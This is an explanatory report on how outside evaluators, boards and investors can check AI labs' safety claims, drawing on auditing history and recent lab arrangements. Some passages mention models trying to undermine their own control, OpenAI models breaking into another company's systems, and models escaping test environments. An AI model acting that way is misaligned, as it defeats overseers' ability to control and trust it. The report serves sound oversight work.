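A second investigation is much less useful if the investigators depend on the lab for income or for being invited back. Andersen depended on Enron in this way, but one scandal can't show how much such dependence matters, because nobody knows what a more independent auditor would have reported about the same accounts. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

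### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the factory's air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules included sensible safeguards, such as requiring audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barring firms from auditing the same factory more than three years running.

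These rules did not produce honest reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

Working with the regulator, the researchers put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

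1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these re-checks earned more than those whose readings did not.

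The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers had the same colleges re-check a sample of those factories too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. For 73% of factories, auditors had reported readings just below the limit, which would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

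The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest made the largest reductions. They had reason to, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten factories in the year before the experiment.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories that could not hire or fire them. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

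Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Re-checks would do little if auditors could still win new clients by being known as lenient, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. Some false reporting continued even under the full package, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

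### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a board thinks there is a 20% chance that a safety claim is false, and it can hire one of two auditors. Both pass 95% of true claims. The strict auditor passes 10% of false claims, and the lenient one passes 80%.

Out of 1,000 such claims, 800 are true and 200 are false. Each auditor passes 760 of the true claims. The strict auditor also passes 20 false ones, so a claim it passes has a 20 in 780 chance of being false, or about 2.6%. The lenient auditor passes 160 false ones, so a claim it passes has a 160 in 920 chance of being false, or about 17%, which is only slightly below the 20% chance before the audit.

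There was a similar gap in Gujarat. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a breach, about a third of the readings they called "within limits" were actually breaches under the old rules, compared with about 8% under the new ones.

An honest lab has a reason to choose the strict auditor, because investors and customers should give its approval more weight. But that works only if they can tell the two auditors apart, and both may write identical reports on a true claim. In Gujarat, the re-checks revealed the difference between strict and lenient auditors.

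### What may not carry over to AI labs

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. A second engineer can repeat a chimney measurement with the same kind of instrument, but no instrument measures catastrophic risk. Re-checks would therefore suit claims about safeguards and procedures better than risk ratings.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. Each of them needs time to learn how a lab works, and reassigning them at random every year would waste much of that knowledge. Someone other than the lab's management could still choose evaluators from a list of qualified organisations and replace them at fixed intervals.

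Money also matters less in the best-known arrangements at AI labs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment of AI-driven research, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. But METR can't do this work without access, and Anthropic decides whether to grant it. An evaluator that needs a lab's permission to return next year has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor who needs the next fee.

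Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between labs and audit firms. They also propose standard contract terms, so that a lab can't shop for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

A levy on labs could supply a central pool, as in the experiment. Investors or insurers could pay instead, since they lose money when a claim is false. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Philanthropists already pay for much of METR's work, which keeps it from depending on the labs but leaves it reliant on donors' continued interest. Governments could pay too, though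 they may struggle to hire experts.

Paying evaluators from a shared pool has the best evidence behind it. Whoever runs the pool could also choose the evaluators and order re-checks. A suitable body would be something like the non-profit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, which would be modelled on the PCAOB and could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Until such a body exists, a lab's independent directors are probably better placed to choose the evaluator than the managers whose claims it will check.

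### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues rank audits of AI labs from AAL-1 to AAL-4, largely by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from greater demand for audits, but the scale is useful whether or not labs buy more of them.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the lab and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. A typical example is testing an unreleased model, which OpenAI has let outside teams do with their own methods since GPT-4. Such an audit can show that a lab misread its own results, but it will probably not reveal that the lab withheld a log or supplied a different version of the model.

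An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the lab's statements and considers risks across the whole company. The auditor might interview staff and compare their answers with logs and settings. That makes it harder for the lab to sustain a lie, because more people would have to repeat it and more records would have to match it, but the auditor still can't rule one out.

The auditor takes even less for granted at the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, but can rule out deception serious enough to matter only at AAL-4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

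One obstacle to outside evaluation is that the lab controls the computers and the records. Researchers are working on provable inference, in which a lab supplies a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the model's inner workings. This would prevent a lab from secretly using a safer model for the test. But making the proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer, so doing it for every request would be impractical.

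Random re-checks would be cheaper. The lab would commit to a record of its requests and answers, and the auditor would later re-run a random sample on a computer that the lab does not control. If the lab had used the wrong model for 1% of requests, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. To detect it, the auditor would also have to distinguish the wrong model's answers from the slight variations that the same model may produce on different machines.

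Neither method can reveal a second set of servers that the lab left out of its records. Both can show which model the lab ran, but not whether that model is safe. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research on these problems, and the leading labs to try AAL-3 methods early.

### What evaluators can see and publish

Outside review of Anthropic's risk claims has become much deeper in about a year. For its 2025 review of a pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For the four-company study, METR had access to each participant's most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

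METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Only for the automated research section did it receive extensive non-public data in addition to the private version of the report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published review, which is a broad power when the review depends on such information. But METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

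In October, Anthropic went further by taking six METR evaluators into its offices. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Readers of Accenture's findings should therefore ask what other business it does with Anthropic, since Andersen's consulting work for Enron was one of its conflicts of interest.

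OpenAI announced its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Brundage and colleagues did not grade these arrangements, so the levels here are rough judgements based on the published terms:

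| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Main limit | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Covered one report on one kind of risk | AAL-1 |
| METR's four-company study, May 2026 | Top internal models and company data | Each company approved disclosure of its non-public information | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
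| METR's review of the misalignment section, August report | The internal version of the report | No evidence beyond the report | AAL-1 at most |
| METR's review of the automated research section, August report | The private report and extensive data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | AAL-2, for one subject |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Access close to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | AAL-2 |
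| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Narrower rights to publish | AAL-1 |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | AAL-1, or AAL-2 if the scope is broad |

None of these arrangements comes near AAL-4. Even the METR staff inside Anthropic work with records that Anthropic keeps.

### A disagreement about scope at OpenAI

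Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's programme appears much more restrictive, and in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers said it fell far short of his promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, but he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. He also thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

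Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a deliberately narrow plan to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan, in which six Apollo staff would spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team would look for such attempts in training, in tests and in the models' work inside OpenAI, and would also study whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

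Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo would learn little about how models behave in tests or when used inside the company. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from answering its main questions.

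Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the agreement. An agreement that lists the models, training stages and records an evaluator may examine would leave less room for such disputes. The public knows about this one partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. A lab can grant that right without revealing trade secrets, and every evaluator should ask for it.

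### What readers could learn from METR's redacted assessment

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest example of deep access with limited publication. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa.

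METR could freely share its main conclusions but not most of its key evidence. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers could still see what METR had concluded and which conclusions depended on hidden evidence. They could also examine its benchmark analysis, which included a conflicting result. When METR added other developers' models, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations, which readers can weigh without seeing confidential information: Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

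Readers had to take other conclusions on trust. For example, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. A detailed account of how a leading lab speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, which should also worry anyone who fears a race between labs. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that would embarrass it, and readers of the public version can't tell which kind of material was removed. Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

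An evaluator that has seen the full text can at least judge the redactions. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) considered the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. In November METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

Another safeguard is to give the full report to someone other than the lab's managers and the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards, and in some cases regulators, receive unredacted reports. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment, but suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted parts.

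Hidden evidence also makes it harder to judge the evaluator. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra, writing before the November assessment, thinks METR came fairly close to that standard when it investigated the July incident at OpenAI. The November assessment was much further from it. Its redactions are a bigger problem for readers who are trying to find out whether METR is a strict auditor than for those who already know it is.

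### Cost and the risk of leaks

METR's November assessment took roughly half a person-year of its staff's time, not counting Anthropic employees' time. In August, METR announced that it had received about $71 million in funding commitments for all its work over the previous six months. That is less than 0.01% of what Anthropic has reportedly committed to spend on computing power. The leading labs can afford outside review. Delay may be a bigger burden for them than fees, because an evaluator needs time from people who are also preparing a release. Both would burden smaller developers more, which is a good reason to ask less of them.

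A leak could be far more expensive. An evaluator with access to several labs is an attractive target for thieves, and its security may be weaker than the labs' own. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

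Labs can reduce the danger by keeping the material on their own premises, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive items to only a few members of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise them. But evaluators who work on site, using the lab's computers, may reveal which records they are opening, and a dishonest lab could use that warning. Evaluators should therefore be able to keep their notes and analysis where the lab can't read them.

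### Few experts, with friends at the labs

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and has reviewed claims by Google and Meta, so its blind spots could affect judgements about most of the leading labs. More evaluators would help only if they were good. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting evaluators and letting organisations pool their specialists. A lab could also ask a second organisation to repeat a small part of each review, which would take fewer experts than two full reviews and still give the first evaluator a reason to be careful.

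The shortage makes social ties hard to avoid. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

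The ties are real, but METR (2026) publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report, which is some evidence that METR isn't lenient. However, it agreed with the report's overall rating, so the case doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded that a lab should stop developing a model.

The objection that embedded evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, but Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation. It would help to give METR a fixed term, allow only the independent directors to end the contract early, and require them to publish their reasons. These terms would keep Anthropic from removing METR quietly, but they wouldn't give METR a bank supervisor's legal powers.

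### When a review reassures people too much

Outside review can make matters worse if people treat the evaluator's presence as approval, as Wirecard encouraged investors to do with KPMG's inquiry. A lab could advertise that independent experts had worked in its offices for months, even if they had seen only a small part of one model's training.

Cotra thinks the labs' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that no lab's public claims cover all the important questions. An evaluator who checked only the published claims could approve every one and miss the main danger. She would rather have outsiders investigate like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and gathering evidence to test them.

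If a lab says a filter covers all its traffic, customers need someone to check that claim. They also need someone who is free to ask about dangers the lab has not mentioned. The contract should therefore let the evaluator add questions during the review, and the evaluator's report should list any questions the lab refused to answer.

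## What can a lab's board check for itself?

A lab's directors can insist on answers that the lab may refuse to give an outside evaluator. They can demand the logs, hire experts and replace the chief executive. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so their directors also have a legal duty to oversee the business, although shareholders rarely manage to enforce it.

### The duty of oversight

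In the 1990s Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million over charges that it had rewarded doctors for sending it patients. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, so any damages would go to the company. In 1996 a Delaware judge approved a settlement with no payment, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention.

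Directors can break this duty by not setting up such a system or by ignoring its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. The law firm Goodwin (2019) describes bad faith as directors knowing that they were not doing their jobs or ignoring red flags. The Caremark judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), it still is.

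A case involving the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries made such suits somewhat easier to bring. In 2015 a listeria outbreak at the company killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and a shareholder alleged that the board's minutes never mentioned them, according to VanHofwegen's summary of *Marchand v. Barnhill*. A lower court dismissed his suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2019 (Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019).

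Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own way to monitor it. Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty also applies to private companies.

In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the directors. The judge also let them try to prove that the board had wrongly treated the first crash as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

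Both rulings let the suits go ahead without finding the directors liable, and both relied heavily on what was missing from the boards' records. A lab's board would be in a much stronger position if it had a safety committee, fixed dates for reviewing risk, a rule about which incidents must reach directors and how soon, and minutes showing what the directors asked. Managing catastrophic risk is plausibly as central to a frontier lab as food safety was to Blue Bell, but no court has ruled on that.

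The duty is easy to meet, because judges ask whether directors made a good-faith effort and seldom assess its quality. Enron's board had an audit committee, scheduled reviews and minutes, and still failed to stop the fraud. Delaware judges are also more willing to blame directors for ignoring lawbreaking than for misjudging a business risk. In 2009 one dismissed a suit over Citigroup's subprime mortgage losses largely for that reason.

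In November 2026, shareholders brought a derivative suit against the directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California. They allege that the board ignored warnings that Google was misleading the public and unlawfully training AI on creative works and people's voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. These shareholders can cite copyright and privacy lawsuits that Google already faces, but a shareholder who thought a lab had rated catastrophic risk too low would have much less evidence to cite, at least until something went wrong.

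### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI's directors used a board's strongest power, firing the chief executive, but the decision was soon reversed. They fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

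Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples in a 2024 interview. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times.

The journalist Keach Hagey describes two incidents of that kind in *The Optimist* (2025). In 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors heard about it from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

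Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that was already available. OpenAI said Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. After reading more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had the right to fire Altman but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

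This partly vindicates Altman, but it does not show that the directors had been well informed about safety. A board that does not trust what its chief executive says about other matters has no good reason to rely on what he says about a safety review.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who fired Altman, gave more detail in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in 2026. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to shut the discussion down, and he sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He admitted that he had believed some second-hand claims without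 checking them with the people involved.

The directors therefore had legal authority but little evidence they could show to staff and investors. They could have ordered an inquiry first, but if Sutskever was right about Altman, it might have ended before it found anything. A board can avoid this dilemma if people who answer to it already check management's statements routinely, because then a check does not signal that the directors suspect anyone.

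### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. That September, after the deaths of several young ChatGPT users, they had warned the board that they would enforce its duty to deploy AI safely (MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*, 2025). They agreed not to object to the plan on certain conditions.

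Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives its papers.

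The same people make up most of both boards, so if the foundation's directors used their power to remove the company's directors, they would mostly be removing themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a further condition that, within a year, at least two foundation directors must not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, became the second such director in September 2026.

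A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the foundation's control "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is some evidence against that. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that requests for data had caused other delays. He reported no pushback. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or what worried the committee.

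Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, asks whether the committee heard about the problems that came before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. If none of this reached the committee, OpenAI had much the same problem as Blue Bell, where managers allegedly knew about the listeria but directors did not. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the later investigation.

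### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has never had a non-profit parent, so it has no comparable agreement with the attorneys general. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors. The seven co-founders share one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and therefore decides the other three seats, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the prospectus, which Lichtenberg (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If no majority of the founders agrees, their share's votes are cast in proportion to the public's votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

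The trustees choose their own successors. Before the listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* report, said the trust could block important decisions but nobody had published its rules. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust therefore influences a release mainly through the directors it picks.

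That influence can be fragile. In early October, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four board seats filled by the trust had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would usually have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed.

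| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally approves a release? | The chief executive or his delegate | Management; a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker had seen no explicit rule that the board decides |
| Who can stop it? | The foundation's safety committee | A majority of the board |
| Who chooses the directors? | The foundation's board | The trust chooses four and the founders in effect choose three |
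| Who can overrule that body? | Nobody inside OpenAI, but the attorneys general can enforce the conditions in court | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

### Google, Meta and xAI

None of the other three labs has a separate body that can appoint directors to protect safety. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes. Google DeepMind spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. The councils that review its models consist of employees.

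Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta and is its chairman and chief executive. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts on the company's social networks and has no say over the release of AI models. In July 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a suit over their oversight of users' privacy on the second day of the trial.

xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024. It became part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, and Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes.

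### An internal audit that answers to directors

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes giving directors their own source of information. In the structure he uses, product teams manage the risks of their own work, specialist risk staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. The auditors would check whether staff ran the tests the safety framework requires, whether each filter covers the traffic it should, and whether incident reports reached the right people. They would not decide whether a model is dangerous.

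Internal audit exposed one of the largest accounting frauds of the Enron period. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, found $3.8 billion of ordinary costs that the company had recorded as investments. When the finance chief, who was also her boss, asked her to postpone the audit, she went to the chairman of the board's audit committee. Enron had hired Andersen to do both its internal and external audits, which left its directors without a second opinion.

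Schuett warns that internal audit slows work down, can be captured by senior managers, and depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. A lab could reduce the risk of capture by letting its independent directors hire the head of internal audit, set the budget and approve any dismissal. Finding skilled auditors would be harder. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers using outside staff, who may be more independent but make it harder to keep secrets.

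### Reports, meetings and exceptions

Directors should receive evaluators' reports directly, before anyone at the lab edits or summarises them. A company's summary can mislead, as Wirecard's summary of KPMG's inquiry did. Trade secrets are a reason to redact the public version of a report, but not the directors' copy, because directors already have a duty of confidentiality.

Directors should also meet evaluators and safety staff without management present. Enron's audit committee never telephoned Andersen between meetings, so it missed Andersen's private objections to Fastow's partnership. At OpenAI, directors learned of the test in India through a chance hallway meeting. Private sessions work best if they happen at every committee meeting, because then nobody has to ask for one and management can't infer who complained. Directors can start by asking each person what they would have put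 in the board papers if they had written them.

The board also needs a register of every open exception to the safety framework. Each entry would list the missing protection, the models and users affected, who approved the exception, and when it expires. FTX had a secret exception for Alameda, and Enron's board approved three waivers for Fastow with too little follow-up. With a register, OpenAI would also have had to state in advance whether it thought GPT-5.3-Codex needed protection against misbehaviour by the model itself.

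Staff can only register the exceptions they know about. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap in its bioweapon filters, so it would not have been in the register. Internal auditors should compare the register with the live settings and report any difference to the board. Incidents need a similar rule. For example, the board could require staff to tell it within two days whenever a model gets out of its test environment, even if they think the incident is unimportant.

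### Reading the evidence and recording the decision

Enron's directors reviewed Fastow's deals from a one-page list and never asked for the approval forms, some of which were missing or unsigned. If one form in four had such a fault, a director who asked for five at random would have had about a 76% chance of finding at least one. Lab directors could check test logs the same way. They should choose the logs themselves, because a selection made by management could mislead them, as Theranos's demonstrations misled investors.

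A director without a machine-learning background can notice that a log shows less testing than the plan required. But judging whether the plan was good enough takes expertise, and directors who lack it need an adviser who works for them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's safety committee, whose members are all part-time, has any staff of its own.

Finally, the board should require a written reason for each release. The most useful part is a statement, dated before the tests, of which results would stop the release. Without it, directors can't easily tell a careful decision from the gradual acceptance of greater risk that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. The record should also include who disagreed and why. Shareholders will sometimes use such a record against the company, as lawyers may fear, but at Blue Bell and Boeing, gaps in the record hurt the directors.

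### When founders control the seats

Even a conscientious board mostly sees what management and staff show it. Random checks and private meetings help, but a few part-time directors can't search hundreds of millions of transcripts, and some of the people they meet will be worried about their jobs or their shares.

Directors who find a serious problem may also be unable to act on it. Founders can replace directors at Meta and in three of Anthropic's seven seats, which gives those directors reason to be cautious. Anthropic's trust better protects the directors it elects, but its power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.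 OpenAI's crisis also showed that staff and investors can undo a board's decision without having a vote on it.

Independent directors are also of little use if they can't judge what they are told, which was a weakness of Theranos's eminent board. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience with drug trials and regulators is relevant, but neither man has a background in AI research. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. OpenAI's foundation is better equipped to judge safety claims because Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers. Anthropic's trust could narrow the gap by giving one of its board seats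 to someone who has tested frontier models for a living.

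## What should an investor check before and after investing?

Investors can't demand a lab's logs or question its engineers as directors can, but they can walk away before they invest. That power is most useful if they agree with the lab beforehand on what it will show them and what happens if a claim turns out to be false.

### Due diligence in practice

A large investor buying into a private company usually runs three inquiries at once. Accountants check the reported revenue against contracts and bank receipts. Lawyers read the contracts, lawsuits and letters from regulators. Engineers test the product and, if the company agrees, read its code. The investor also calls customers. Companies tend to offer a list of satisfied customers, so a careful investor asks for the full list and chooses whom to call, including some former customers.

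The company then gives representations and warranties, which are written statements of fact in the purchase agreement, such as "no regulator is investigating us". An attached schedule lists the exceptions. If a warranty is false, the contract may let the investor refuse to complete the deal or claim compensation. Warranties are useful even with an honest company, because somebody has to check the facts before signing. But adding "to the company's knowledge" greatly weakens a warranty, because the statement then counts as true if the managers didn't know about the problem.

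Weeks can pass between signing and closing, when the investor pays. At closing, an officer of the company usually certifies that the warranties are still true, and a careful investor repeats the most important checks. Afterwards the investor depends on information rights, such as the right to receive quarterly accounts, inspect records or observe board meetings. Companies usually give these rights only to larger investors, and most of them end when the company lists on a stock exchange.

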